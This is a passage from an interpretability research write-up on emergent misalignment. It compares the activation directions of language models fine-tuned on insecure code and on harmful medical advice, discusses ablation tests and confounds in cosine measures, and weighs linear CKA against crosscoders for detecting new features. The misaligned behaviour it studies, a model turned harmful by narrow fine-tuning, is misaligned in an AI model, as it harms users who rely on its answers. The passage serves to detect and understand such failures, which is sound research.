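The directions are similar when the training data have a similar format. Consistent with this, ablating the medical model's own direction made OLMo less misaligned, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction made it more misaligned. Soligo and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold for datasets of advice or conversation, but not for emergent misalignment in general.

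### What could inflate these cosines

Subtracting one group's average response from the other's cancels the model's overall mean, but the resulting direction still includes every other average difference between the groups, such as length, topic and tone. Suppose two such directions share a common part that is twice as long as the part specific to each, and the specific parts are orthogonal to it and to each other. The cosine between the directions is then 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, even if the common part has nothing to do with misalignment.

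An outlier dimension could have the same effect, as it did for the negation directions in the larger Gemma-3 models. The OLMo results partly rule this out, because a coordinate that dominated every direction would also have raised the cosines with insecure code. But the effect could still come from a coordinate that is large only in responses written as advice. Recomputing the cosines without the largest coordinate would test this.

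Nguyen and colleagues included other controls in that study. Their matched sentence pairs differed little in topic or length, and they tested each direction in languages other than the one it came from. The English direction added a negation in 48 to 100% of translations and removed one in 77 to 99%, while random directions typically had no effect.

The same approach would suit misalignment. One could match harmful and harmless answers to the same questions, ablate one model's misalignment direction in another model, and compare the result with ablating a random direction. The comparison should include how coherent the answers are, because ablating a direction that overlaps with the model's mean activation could damage the model in general. Ablation sets the component along that direction to zero instead of to its usual value.

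### What whole-layer scores and feature-level diffs detect

Whole-layer scores can easily miss a single new feature. Suppose a layer has an effective dimension of 20, and fine-tuning adds a feature in a new direction that is active on 1% of inputs. Even if the feature's squared length when active equals the layer's total variance, linear CKA between the two versions is about 0.999. A crosscoder can learn a latent for such a feature, and researchers can then see which texts activate it.

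| Change in the second model | Linear CKA | Crosscoder length ratios | More direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shift on every input | no change | no change | difference between average activations |
| Rotation of the whole layer | no change | no change | cosine between the two decoder vectors of each latent |
| Larger activations overall | no change | move towards that model, unless normalised | activation lengths |
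| A new feature on a few inputs | hardly any change | may reveal it, if a latent captures it | steering along the feature |
| An old feature on new inputs | depends on its variance | may show two exclusive latents | inputs on which each latent is active |
| A broad rearrangement of the inputs | falls | spread over many latents | neighbour overlap |

(The check for rotation requires two versions of one model, because it compares coordinates directly.)

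A whole-layer score is more useful in the last row because it uses all of the activations, including the part a crosscoder fails to reconstruct. It also gives the same result for the same inputs, whereas a crosscoder's latents can change with the random seed.

Neither approach shows that a difference causes the behaviour of interest. Ciaperoni and colleagues add that features found by a crosscoder may influence behaviour without being specific to the fine-tuning being studied, and they recommend placebo controls. Their copy trained on correct medical advice could also serve as one, since a latent that appears only in the harmful model is a better candidate for steering and ablation tests than one that also appears in the copy.
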